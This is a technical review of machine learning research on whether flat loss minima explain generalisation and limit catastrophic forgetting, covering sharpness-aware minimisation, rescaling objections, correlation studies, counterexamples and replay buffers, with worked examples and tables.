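| Worst-case loss rise for a step of length $\rho = 0.1$ | $\tfrac12 \rho^2 \lambda_{\max}$ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Average loss rise for a random step of the same length | $\tfrac12 \rho^2\, \mathrm{tr}\,H / 1000$ | 0.001 | 0.01 |

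A is far sharper in the worst case, but B is ten times sharper on average, because a random step rarely points along A's one steep direction. Keskar and colleagues found sharp minima somewhat like A, where the loss rose steeply along only about 5 percent of directions. So they also searched random 100-dimensional subspaces, and the large-batch solutions were again much sharper than the small-batch ones.

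### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A correlation between sharpness and accuracy would be more convincing if reducing sharpness on purpose also improved accuracy. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, tried this with SAM. Their starting point was a bound that holds with high probability under some technical conditions:

$$L(w) \le \max_{\|d\| \le \rho} \hat L(w+d) + h\!\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{\rho^2}\right)$$

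Here $h$ is an increasing function. The first term is the worst training loss within distance $\rho$, and the second is small if the weights are small compared with that distance. Foret and colleagues replaced the second term with ordinary weight decay, which gives the objective

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|d\| \le \rho} \hat L(w+d) + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

Finding the true maximum at every step would take too long, so SAM approximates it. Each update has two steps:

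1. Compute the gradient at the current weights and move a distance $\rho$ uphill, to $\tilde w = w + \rho\, \nabla \hat L(w) / \|\nabla \hat L(w)\|$.
2. Compute the gradient at $\tilde w$, go back to $w$, and apply that second gradient there: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \hat L(\tilde w)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

An example with a single weight and no weight decay shows the effect. A sharp valley has loss $50w^2$, and a flat one has loss $\tfrac12 w^2$. Both losses are zero at the bottom, so their minima are equally good by ordinary training loss. But the worst loss within $\rho = 0.2$ of the bottom is 2 in the sharp valley and 0.02 in the flat one. The table follows one update from $w = 0.01$ with a learning rate of 0.01.

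| | Sharp valley | Flat valley |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Point uphill | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gradient at that point | 21 | 0.21 |
| New weight with gradient descent | 0 | 0.0099 |
| New weight with SAM | −0.20 | 0.0079 |

In the sharp valley, gradient descent reaches the bottom in one step. SAM jumps to −0.2 and then alternates between −0.2 and 0.2, where the loss is 2. In a real loss landscape, jumps like this could carry the weights out of the valley. In the flat valley, SAM settles within about 0.001 of the bottom.

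SAM needs two gradients per update, so it takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training. To compensate, Foret and colleagues let ordinary training run for twice as many epochs on CIFAR and reported its better result. SAM reduced the test error of a WideResNet, a common image classifier, from 3.5 to 2.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8 to 16.5 percent on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it reduced the error of a much deeper network, ResNet-152, from 20.3 to 18.4 percent. It also helped when they fine-tuned networks that were already very accurate.

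Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) found flatter minima, as intended. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM.

In the experiment most relevant to memorisation, 40 percent of the CIFAR-10 training labels were randomly changed. Ordinary training reached 68.8 percent accuracy on correctly labelled test images, and SAM reached 93.4 percent. A network can fit a random label only by memorising it, so SAM evidently made such memorisation less damaging.

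But another of their results doesn't fit the bound well. The bound concerns the loss over the whole training set, whereas in practice SAM looks for the worst direction separately for each small group of training examples. Smaller groups gave better test accuracy, and sharpness measured on small groups predicted the generalisation gap better than sharpness measured on large ones. If flatness of the full training loss were the whole explanation, we would expect the opposite.

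### The rescaling objection

A more basic problem is that two networks can compute the same function but have very different sharpness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows this for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU by ten makes its output ten times larger, and dividing all the weights out of it by ten cancels the change. This rescaling can change the sharpness, but the network still gives the same answer for every input, so its accuracy on fresh examples doesn't change.

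Two weights are enough to show what happens to the curvature. Let the model multiply its input by $w_1 w_2$, and let the loss be

$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac12 (w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$$

The points $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both have zero loss and define the same function. The second derivatives with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ are $w_2^2$ and $w_1^2$, so the trace of the Hessian is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second. One eigenvalue is zero at both points, so the largest eigenvalue equals the trace.

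Dinh and colleagues proved that this problem affects most common measures:

- For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue as large as one likes at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian. In deeper networks, it can do the same to many eigenvalues at once.
- The region of low loss around every minimum has infinite volume, because it extends along all the rescaled copies. By the 1997 definition, every minimum would then be equally flat.
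- Rescaling can shrink the first layer until a small step sets it to zero. The network then gives the same output for every input, so the worst loss nearby is high however good the original solution was.

They could not find a similar problem with sharpness measured in random subspaces, which Keskar and colleagues had also used. But they showed that this measure also fails for networks with weight normalisation, a technique that makes the output independent of the length of some weight vectors.

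The objection refutes any claim that sharpness alone determines generalisation. Sharpness could still correlate with generalisation among the minima that training reaches, since training may rarely end at a point like $(10, 0.1)$. Dinh and colleagues conclude that researchers need to define flatness more carefully.

### Measures that rescaling cannot change

One reply is to measure changes in proportion to the size of each weight. In the two-weight example, multiplying each second derivative by the square of its weight and adding the results gives

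$$w_1^2 \cdot w_2^2 + w_2^2 \cdot w_1^2 = 2$$

at both points. A 10 percent change in either weight raises the loss by about 0.005, whichever version of the network we start from. This also brings the measure closer to the original description-length argument, in which precision matters only relative to the range of the weights. Measures such as relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm build on the same idea, although their formulas differ.

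Another reply is to rescale each network to its flattest version before comparing them. Among all pairs with $w_1 w_2 = 1$, the trace is lowest at $(1, 1)$, where it is 2. If a network that generalises badly has a high trace even in its flattest version, rescaling can't explain the connection between sharpness and poor generalisation.

### Correlations across thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested about 40 measures on convolutional networks. They chose three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, learning rate and batch size, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. They trained every network to a cross-entropy loss of about 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not determine the result. Repeated runs, and runs on a dataset of house numbers, gave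 similar findings.

To measure worst-case sharpness, they found the largest distance the weights could move, whatever the direction, with training error staying at or below 10 percent, and divided the size of the weights by that distance. A second version scaled each weight's movement to that weight's size. They then ranked the networks by sharpness and by generalisation gap, and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of networks, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they are unrelated.

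| Setting that varies | Worst-case sharpness | Adjusted for weight size |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Learning rate | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Weight decay | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Batch size | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Width | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Dropout | −0.36 | 0.15 |
| All networks together | 0.40 | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on about 70 percent of pairs. Sharpness did better overall than the other kinds of measure, many of which came from well-known theory. Several measures based on the size of the weights had correlations with the wrong sign.

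The overall figure alone is weak evidence, because a measure that recorded only the network's depth and otherwise guessed would reach 0.36. The seven separate rows are more informative, since the depth-only measure would average 0.11 across them, compared with 0.40 for worst-case sharpness and 0.52 for the adjusted version.

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, is the exception. It usually reduces the generalisation gap, but in these networks it tended to go with higher worst-case sharpness. The correlation became slightly positive after adjustment for weight size.

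Jiang and colleagues also measured how much sharpness helps predict which of two networks has the larger gap once one or two of the settings are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, worst-case sharpness scored 0.022 and the adjusted version 0.054. For comparison, an estimate of the true gap with a random error of about 5 percentage points would score 0.050. The adjusted measure therefore adds some information beyond those settings, but not much.

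*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) later found that the correlation between flatness and generalization depends on the choice of model, according to *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026). The convolutional networks of 2019 may therefore be a favourable case.

### Better networks at sharper minima

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that regularised networks are often sharper than unregularised ones, though they should be flatter if flatness explained why regularisation works. They trained three kinds of image classifier, including a vision transformer, on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. Their measures included relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, so weight rescaling doesn't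 explain the result.

The regularised networks usually had higher accuracy on test images. They also tended to be more robust to corrupted images, to give more reliable probabilities and to agree more with one another across runs. Even SAM often increased sharpness by these measures. This is consistent with Foret and colleagues' finding that SAM lowered Hessian eigenvalues, which are a different measure of sharpness.

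The pattern also depended on which networks Mason-Williams and colleagues compared. Among 240 networks trained on CIFAR-10, flatness correlated strongly with a small generalisation gap when training used no regularisation, but not when it used both augmentation and SAM. They liken this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

Some researchers propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In experiments with artificial data, they moved two classes closer together, so the networks had to draw a tighter boundary between them. Sharpness rose even though the networks still classified new examples perfectly. A boundary with little room on either side requires precise weights, whether or not the network has memorised anything.

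Confidence on the training images may also explain part of the difference. For a single example, the trace of the Hessian for the last layer's weights is

$$\|h\|^2 \left(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\right)$$

where $h$ is the vector of features entering that layer and $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. If a network gives a cat picture a 99 percent probability of being a cat and 1 percent of being a dog, the factor in brackets is 0.02. At 80 and 20 percent it is 0.32, sixteen times as large. The network that has memorised the picture therefore looks flatter, for much the same reason that memorised examples produce tiny gradients. Augmentation makes the training images harder to fit with such certainty. Weighting the curvature by the size of the weights reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Jiang and colleagues limited the problem by stopping every network at nearly the same training loss.

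### Preventing flatness during grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and only much later begins to do well on new examples. This delay lets researchers intervene between the two phases. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Han and colleagues in which preventing relative flatness from improving during training also made it harder for the network to move beyond memorisation. This would suggest that some form of flatness is necessary for generalisation.

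Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, argues that the intervention did not act on relative flatness itself. For the last layer and one example, relative flatness is

$$\kappa = \|h\|^2\, \mathrm{tr}(W^\top P W), \qquad P = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top$$

where each row of $W$ holds one class's weights. Han and colleagues used an upper bound that is easier to compute:

$$B = \|W\|^2 \|h\|^2 \left(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\right)$$

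Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ shifts all the class scores by the same amount. This leaves the probabilities and $\kappa$ unchanged, but it can make $B$ arbitrarily large. Suppose a single feature has value 1 and the weights for two classes are 3 and 1, so $\|W\|^2 = 10$. Adding 10 to both weights doesn't change the network's predictions, but $\|W\|^2$ becomes $13^2 + 11^2 = 290$, and $B$ becomes 29 times as large.

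A training penalty based on $B$ can therefore push two identical classifiers towards different predictions. Opazo confirmed this in 45 paired tests of a single update, using deliberately large shifts. Subtracting the average row from $W$ beforehand solved the problem. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, interventions of this kind strongly but reversibly suppressed generalisation. The evidence that they specifically delayed generalisation after memorisation was less consistent.

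The grokking result still shows that a penalty of this kind can hinder generalisation. It is weaker evidence that flatness is necessary for generalisation, because the penalty also changed the network in ways that depend on its particular weights, even though different weights can represent the same function.

### When flat minima fail

Mathematical counterexamples avoid these measurement problems. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, used an especially demanding definition of flatness, which requires the training loss to stay exactly zero everywhere within some distance of the minimum. They also assumed that the loss is smooth and convex, so it has no separate valleys. They proved that even under these conditions, a flat minimum can have a high population loss while a sharp minimum of the same training loss generalises as well as possible.

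A simplified example shows how. Each training example consists of 1,024 coin flips $z_j$, each 0 or 1. The model has one weight per coin, and its loss is

$$\ell(w; z) = \sum_j z_j \max(w_j, 0)^2$$

With ten training examples, a given coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing on 0 every time. The chance that this happens to at least one coin is about 63 percent. If it does, the training loss doesn't depend on that coin's weight. If that weight is 1 and all the others are −0.5, the training loss is zero and stays zero when the weights move by up to 0.5 in any direction, so the minimum is perfectly flat. But half of all fresh examples have a 1 for that coin, which makes the population loss 0.5.

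Setting every weight to zero gives a population loss of zero, but this solution is not flat, because the training loss rises as soon as almost any weight becomes positive. The bad solution is flat in the crucial direction only because the training data contain no information about that direction, which is more likely with few examples.

Schliserman and colleagues then asked whether algorithms designed to find flat minima avoid such solutions. A version of SAM that uses the true worst point in each neighbourhood converges to a flat minimum, but the population loss can still be high. Standard SAM, which approximates that point with one gradient step, can converge to a sharp minimum and also generalise badly. Ordinary gradient descent generalises as well as possible in the same setting. The harm can grow with the number of steps and the square of the radius $\rho$, so it may be small when training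 is short and the radius is small.

An earlier counterexample uses an actual neural network. According to Schliserman and colleagues, *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) identified cases in which two-layer ReLU networks have flat minima (measured by the trace of the Hessian) that fail to generalise. In experiments, SAM could still generalise in those cases. If so, SAM must succeed partly because of something other than the flatness of the minimum it reaches.

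That counterexample requires each training input to be a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A unit can then respond to one training example and ignore the rest, which amounts to memorising that example.

### When the flattest minima generalise

Vardhan and colleagues object that these counterexamples depend on unusual data, in which the entries of every input take only two possible values, and that the convex counterexample also uses a specially designed loss. They studied two-layer networks with random Gaussian inputs and labels that depend on only a few directions in the input. The number of examples $n$ equals the input dimension, and the hidden layer has at least $n$ units, so the network can fit its training data exactly in many ways.

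They first considered solutions that fit the data but whose first-layer weights point away from the directions that matter. For ReLU networks, even the flattest rescaled version of such a solution has a trace at least about $\sqrt{n}$ times the lowest possible, ignoring constants and logarithms, or about 100 times with 10,000 examples. Rescaling can therefore make a bad solution flatter, but not as flat as the flattest solutions.

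Their second result covers every solution that fits the data and has a trace within a constant factor of the lowest possible. If the labels contain little noise and the network can approximate the true function well, all such solutions have a small population loss, which shrinks as $n$ grows. A trace close to the minimum therefore guarantees good generalisation under these conditions. A moderately low trace doesn't, and a solution with a high trace can still generalise well.

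It is unclear how often this guarantee applies in practice. It covers two-layer networks and simple data, and it doesn't show that ordinary training or SAM comes close to the lowest possible trace.

### A narrower hypothesis

The best argument for the flat-minima hypothesis is that SAM improved already well-tuned networks, and that Jiang and colleagues found sharpness predicted the generalisation gap better overall than other kinds of measure. Vardhan and colleagues add a setting in which the connection between flatness and generalisation can be proved despite rescaling. The best argument against the hypothesis is that networks trained with augmentation can be both sharper and more accurate, and that a perfectly flat minimum can generalise badly.

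The general rule that flat minima generalise and sharp ones do not is therefore false. Most of the evidence fits a narrower claim that among similar networks trained to the same loss, the flatter one often has a smaller generalisation gap, especially if the measure of flatness accounts for the size of the weights and training uses little regularisation. Whether flatness causes the smaller gap is still uncertain. SAM improves accuracy, but the results with small groups of examples and with two-layer networks suggest that a flatter training loss is not the only reason.

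Rescaling is less of a problem for the claim that flatness protects old tasks, because training on a new task starts from one particular set of weights. Increasing the second weight by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.005 at $(1, 1)$ but to 0.5 at $(10, 0.1)$, even though the two networks computed the same function before the change.

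## Theory: how flatness could limit forgetting when tasks change

Suppose a network finishes the cat-and-dog task with weights $w_1$, and training on cows and horses then moves them to $w_2$. The displacement is $\Delta w = w_2 - w_1$. Mirzadeh and colleagues estimate how much this raises the cat-and-dog loss $L_1$ with a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near $w_1$ from its slope and curvature there:

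$$L_1(w_2) - L_1(w_1) \approx \Delta w^\top \nabla L_1(w_1) + \tfrac12\, \Delta w^\top H\, \Delta w$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of $L_1$ at $w_1$. If training on the first task ended at a minimum, the gradient is zero and the first term disappears. No direction has a higher curvature than the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, so

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac12\, \Delta w^\top H\, \Delta w \;\le\; \tfrac12\, \lambda_{\max} \|\Delta w\|^2$$

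Moving the parameters a distance of 0.1 along a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss by $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 0.5$, while moving them the same distance along a direction with curvature 1 raises it by 0.005.

The formula squares the distance the weights move, so a larger move can easily cancel the benefit of flatness. If a training recipe halves the curvature to 50 but makes the weights move twice as far, forgetting doubles from 0.5 to 1. Mirzadeh and colleagues face this trade-off with the learning rate. A high rate helps the network find a flat minimum on the first task, but it also moves the weights further on later ones. They suggest starting with a high rate and lowering it with each task.

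They also argue that a flat minimum on the new task can shorten the displacement. Suppose training stops once the new loss is within 0.01 of its minimum. Along a direction with curvature 100, the weights must then be within 0.014 of the minimum, but with curvature 1 they can stop 0.14 away. The displacement could therefore be shorter, but it need not be, because training may continue past that point.

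### What the bound assumes

The bound assumes that the network has converged on the old task. In one dimension, if the weight stopped short of the minimum by a tenth of the distance it later moves, forgetting is 20 percent higher than the formula predicts when the weight moves further away, and 20 percent lower when it moves back through the minimum. After a single pass through the data, a network may be much further from a minimum than that, and the slope of the loss may matter more than its curvature. Training on the new task can then even reduce the loss on the old one, which the formula rules out because it assumes that training starts at a minimum.

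By the third task, the weights have already left the first task's minimum, so the rise in the first task's loss depends on their total displacement since that task ended. If the second task moved them by 0.1 along a direction with curvature 100, the first task's loss rose by 0.5. If the third task moves them another 0.1 in the same direction, the total rise is 2, so the second move adds three times as much loss as the first. If the third task instead moves them 0.1 in the opposite direction, the loss returns to its value at the minimum.

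The displacement must also be small, because the expansion leaves out terms that grow with the cube of the displacement. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning*, checked this on five tasks of rotated digits, using a network small enough to compute the whole Hessian. With a very low learning rate, the weights moved by 1.2 on average, the old tasks' loss rose by 0.30, and the expansion was off by 0.15, half the size of the rise. With a learning rate a thousand times higher, the weights moved by 8.2, the loss rose by 2.26, and the expansion was off by 1.55.

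Mirzadeh and colleagues measured displacements of 73 to 178 on Permuted MNIST, with largest eigenvalues between 2.2 and 7.7. With these values, the formula gives bounds between about 5,900 and 123,000, which are far too high to predict a change in loss. The researchers concede that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad in general, but cite evidence that the loss of large networks is almost convex around their minima. Even though its values are wrong, the bound could still be useful if flatter networks tend to forget less.

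Finally, $H$ has to be the Hessian of the old task's own loss. With replay, most of the data needed to compute it have been discarded by the time training on the new task changes the weights.

### Why the direction of movement matters

The bound is exact only if the weights move along the direction of highest curvature. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest treating the displacement as random relative to the old task's Hessian, because it comes from training on a different task. A random step in many dimensions rarely follows the direction of highest curvature, so the average curvature (the trace divided by the number of weights) would then predict forgetting better than the largest eigenvalue.

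The same displacement of the weights can raise the loss far more in the steepest direction than in a typical random one. For example, if a network has a million weights, a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 100 and a trace of 1,000, its average curvature is 0.001. A displacement of 0.1 would then raise the loss by 0.5 in the steepest direction and by 0.000005 in a typical random direction.

Real displacements are not random, however. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how the first updates on a new task align with the old task's Hessian. Nearly 10 percent of the update's squared length lay along the 0.06 percent of directions with the highest curvature, compared with about 0.06 percent for a random update. This happened even when the old task was image classification and the new one was text sentiment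 analysis.

They write forgetting as

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac12\, \alpha\, \|\Delta w\|^2\, \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,H}{p}$$

where $p$ is the number of weights and $\alpha$ is the curvature along the displacement divided by the average curvature. A random displacement has an $\alpha$ of about 1, whereas Peng and colleagues found values of around 1,000. In the example with a million weights, this would raise the loss by 0.005. The largest eigenvalue overestimates that figure a hundredfold, and the average curvature underestimates it a thousandfold.

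The old weights can produce this alignment. Suppose a network passes an input of 1 to two hidden units, then multiplies their values by 10 and 0.1 and adds the results. With a squared loss, the old task's curvature is 100 for the first unit's incoming weight and 0.01 for the second's. The new task's gradient reaches these weights through the same two factors, so it is 100 times larger for the first weight. Training on the new task therefore changes the first weight faster, which is also the one the old task is more sensitive to.

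Peng and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. Training on the old task leaves each layer responding strongly to only a few directions, and both the old task's curvature and the new task's gradient depend on those layers. The proof covers only the first training step on a new task whose data is made by randomly rotating the old inputs.

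If direction matters this much, restricting the direction of weight updates should reduce forgetting without making the minimum flatter. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that, where the second-order approximation holds, there is no forgetting if and only if every update avoids all the directions in which the old losses curve. They then blocked movement along the 20 steepest directions of each old task. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, forgetting fell from 29 to 16 points in a convolutional network and from 25 to 11 in a vision transformer, though results varied widely between runs.

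Peng and colleagues added a further restriction to a method that already steers updates this way. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, backward transfer improved from −8.4 to −1.4 points. The weights moved about as far as before and the old tasks' average curvature did not fall, so the improvement seems to come from moving the weights in a better direction.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore focus on the curvature along the path the weights take in later training. They note that nobody training the first model knows which direction that path will follow. A method such as SAM has to lower the curvature in many directions, which may or may not include the ones that later training will use.

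### Rescaling when training continues

Dinh and colleagues described a rescaling that changes a network's sharpness but not its outputs. If the weights of the original and rescaled networks move by the same amount in the same direction, the sharper network forgets more, but training won't move them identically. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) point out in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that rescaled copies of a network have the same loss but can have different gradients, so training can take them along different paths.

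Suppose that, for the model with output $w_1 w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are now single weights, the old task requires an output of 1 and the new task requires 2, both with a squared loss. The table compares the two copies under gradient descent on the new task.

| | Flat copy, (1, 1) | Sharp copy, (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue on the old task | 2 | 100 |
| Old loss after one step with learning rate 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
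| Displacement after learning the new task in small steps | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Old loss after learning the new task | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After one step, the sharp copy has forgotten far more, but it has already learned the new task, while the flat copy has barely started. Once both have learned it, they have forgotten equally, because the flat copy had to move almost six times as far. The new task fully determines the output here, so neither copy could have kept the old answer. A real network has many ways to fit new data, and some may preserve performance on the old task. Still, even when coordinates are fixed, comparing two networks by sharpness can mislead unless the comparison also accounts for how far each will move.

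Training can also undo an artificial rescaling. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), rescaling a network's weights partway through training made its sharpness jump. The steep gradients briefly pushed the network away from zero training error, but it then returned to almost the same function.

### Protection without good generalisation

Forgetting is measured by comparing the same loss at two sets of weights, so the argument applies to bad solutions as well as good ones. A network that classifies 60 percent of cats and dogs correctly, and still does so five tasks later, has not forgotten the task. Flatness could therefore protect old tasks even if the flat-minima hypothesis were false. Watts and colleagues found something like this in language models. Models pretrained with SAM had a loss similar to or slightly worse than that of models pretrained in the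 usual way, but kept more of their original ability when trained further.

The two ideas are not completely independent, though. Flatness limits forgetting on fresh examples only if the loss on those examples is flat, which a flat training loss doesn't guarantee. In the earlier coin-flip example, the training loss didn't depend on one coin's weight. If a later task moved that weight from 0 to 1, the training loss would stay at zero, but the loss on fresh examples would rise by 0.5. So for flatness to limit forgetting, the curvature on the old task's training set must roughly match the curvature on fresh data, even if flat minima don't generalise any better than sharp ones.

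### Whose landscape is flat?

An optimiser can flatten the old task's full training loss only while it has the old task's data. After the task shift, it has only the buffer and the new data. Using SAM on the first task is therefore a different intervention from using it during replay.

A small buffer leaves most directions unconstrained. Suppose the network gives each picture a single score $f$, trains with a squared loss, and fits all $m$ stored pictures exactly. The buffer's Hessian is then

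$$H_{\text{buffer}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j g_j^\top, \qquad g_j = \nabla_w f(w; x_j)$$

Each stored picture adds curvature along one direction, so $m$ pictures produce at most $m$ nonzero eigenvalues. With 100 stored pictures and a million weights, the buffer loss is flat in at least 999,900 independent directions. A displacement perpendicular to every $g_j$ hardly changes the scores of the stored cats, but it can change the score of a fresh cat whose gradient is not perpendicular to it. If the curvature along some direction is 0.1 on the buffer and 10 on fresh cats, a displacement of 0.3 raises the buffer loss by 0.0045 and the fresh loss by 0.45.

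Before replay begins, a random buffer gives an unbiased estimate of the full training set's curvature along any direction chosen in advance. Once the model trains on those examples, the estimate becomes biased low, as does the buffer's estimate of the loss. An optimiser that searches for weights where the buffer loss is flat will partly find weights where it is flat only because of which examples the buffer happens to contain.

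Memorising the replay buffer also makes the loss on it look flat. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* describes a network that kept training after it had classified every training digit correctly. Its measured sharpness fell, although the function it computed and its training error did not change. Replay can likewise lower the measured sharpness on stored examples, even if the network is still just as likely to forget the rest of the old task.

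SAM may have a further problem once the model has memorised the replay buffer. Its uphill step follows the gradient of the whole batch, and memorised examples contribute almost nothing to that gradient, so the step would mostly increase the loss on the new task rather than the old one.

Some methods use the buffer to decide which directions in weight space to protect. *Flattening Sharpness for Dynamic Gradient Projection Memory Benefits Continual Learning* (2021) uses stored examples to estimate which directions matter for old tasks, then looks for the worst new-task loss along those directions. If a direction matters for the discarded examples but can't be identified from the stored ones, this search will leave it out. The misplaced ridge in Verwimp and colleagues' work shows that even the edge of the old task's low-loss region can be wrong when estimated from a buffer.

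### Flat minima from 60 images

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured how flatness depends on the amount of data. They trained networks on subsets of MNIST ranging from 60 images to all 60,000 and compared the size of the low-loss region, or basin, around each solution.

1. Choose a random direction in weight space, scaled to the size of each layer's weights to reduce the effect of rescaling.
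2. Move outwards from the solution until the loss on that dataset exceeds 0.1, and record the distance $r$.
3. Repeat this for 500 directions and average $r^n$, where $n$ is the number of weights. The basin's volume is proportional to this average.

Because the distance is raised to the power $n$, the volume is extremely sensitive to the largest distance. Their MNIST network has about 235,000 weights, so a basin 1 percent wider in every direction has about $10^{1016}$ times the volume. A single direction with an unusually large distance could also make a small basin look large. But the mean and the smallest distance generally gave the same ranking as the volume, as did other loss thresholds.

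On the loss over just the 60 images, the networks trained on only those images had larger basins than the networks trained on all 60,000, but their test accuracy was 67.5 percent, compared with 97.7 percent. The networks trained on all 60,000 also fit the 60 images, but their minima are sharper on that loss, plausibly because recognising thousands of unusual digits takes more precise weights than separating 60. Part of the difference may also come from confidence, since training only on the 60 images can push their loss lower, so the loss has to rise further to reach the threshold.

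When Fan and colleagues added images that a network had not trained on, its large basin shrank quickly, and often its loss exceeded the threshold even at the centre. Results were similar on CIFAR-10 and on datasets of house numbers and clothing. The pattern was less consistent in two smaller problems, modular arithmetic and separating points on a spiral, where networks trained on more data sometimes had the larger basins.

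Sharpness does not itself improve generalisation, however. Networks that also trained on wrongly labelled images usually had smaller basins and generalised badly. With the dataset held fixed, SAM found larger basins and modestly improved accuracy. The table gives MNIST test accuracy in percent.

| Optimiser | 60 images | 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (AdamW) | 67.5 | 97.7 |
| With SAM | 67.8 | 97.8 |

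With 60 images, SAM added 0.3 points, while training on the full dataset added about 30 points. SAM helped more on the spiral problem with little data. Fan and colleagues suggest that flatness matters most when the dataset is large enough to represent the full distribution but small enough for accuracy to vary between networks.

### Flattening the loss on a small buffer

Fan and colleagues trained each network on a single dataset without replay, so any lesson for continual learning is an inference. Their 60 MNIST images amount to about six per class, similar to a very small replay buffer. A network that has just finished an old task resembles the one trained on all 60,000 images. It is accurate, but its loss may look sharp on the few images kept in the buffer. An optimiser that prefers flat regions of the buffer loss could then move the network from this solution towards a flatter one that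 fits only the stored images.

This pull may be weak in practice, because replay starts from the old solution rather than random weights, and the new data limit where the weights can go. But Chaudhry and colleagues showed, by training on ten stored digits alone, that starting from a good solution is not enough on its own. The modest gains from SAM at a fixed dataset size suggest that flattening the buffer loss could help a little, but it can't replace the information in the discarded images.

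If this reasoning is right, flattening the loss should work better during the old task, while all its data are available, than during replay from a small buffer. The difference should shrink as the buffer grows. Testing this would require measuring the curvature of the loss on fresh examples of the old task, along the direction the weights later move, because the loss on the buffer could be flat even if the loss on fresh examples is not.

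## Experiments on training recipes and pretraining

The bound on forgetting multiplies the old task's curvature by the square of the distance the weights move. If a training recipe leads to a flatter minimum and less forgetting, the recipe may also have kept the weights from moving as far, or produced features that suit both tasks, so that learning the second does little damage to the first. An experiment on flatness has to rule out both explanations to show that lower curvature reduced the forgetting.

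### A recipe for stable training

In 2020, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained small networks on five versions of MNIST in a row, without replay. Their "stable" recipe combines dropout, small batches and a high learning rate that drops after each task. Their "plastic" recipe has no dropout and a constant learning rate. With the stable recipe, the networks forgot much less, the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian were much smaller, and the weights stayed closer to the earlier solutions. Both factors in the bound, curvature and distance, fell, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

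They also trained networks with many other combinations of settings, all of which reached about 90 percent accuracy on the second task. Forgetting correlated strongly with the bound, $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta w\|^2$. But the bound includes the displacement, $\|\Delta w\|$, which could produce this correlation even if curvature had no effect.

A better test used each recipe on each of two Permuted MNIST tasks, giving four combinations. The stable recipe used 25 percent dropout, batches of 16, and a learning rate that fell to 40 percent of its value after the first task. The plastic recipe used batches of 256, with no dropout or learning rate decay. The last column gives the bound, calculated from the two columns before it.

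| First task | Second task | Forgetting | Largest eigenvalue | Displacement | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.61 | 2.2 | 73 | 5,900 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.77 | 2.2 | 174 | 33,600 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.45 | 7.7 | 75 | 21,500 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.37 | 7.7 | 178 | 123,000 |

The forgetting figures are probably percentage points of accuracy, although the paper's formula uses the loss. The first task's recipe almost entirely determines the curvature, and the second task's recipe determines the displacement. With the displacement at about 74, using the plastic recipe for the first task raised forgetting from 1.61 to 12.45. A smaller displacement therefore can't explain the whole effect, so some property of the first solution must also have reduced forgetting.

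The largest eigenvalue is a poor guide to forgetting here. The bound squares the displacement, so a stable first task followed by a plastic second one should cause more forgetting than the reverse order. The network forgot less than half as much as it did in the reverse order.

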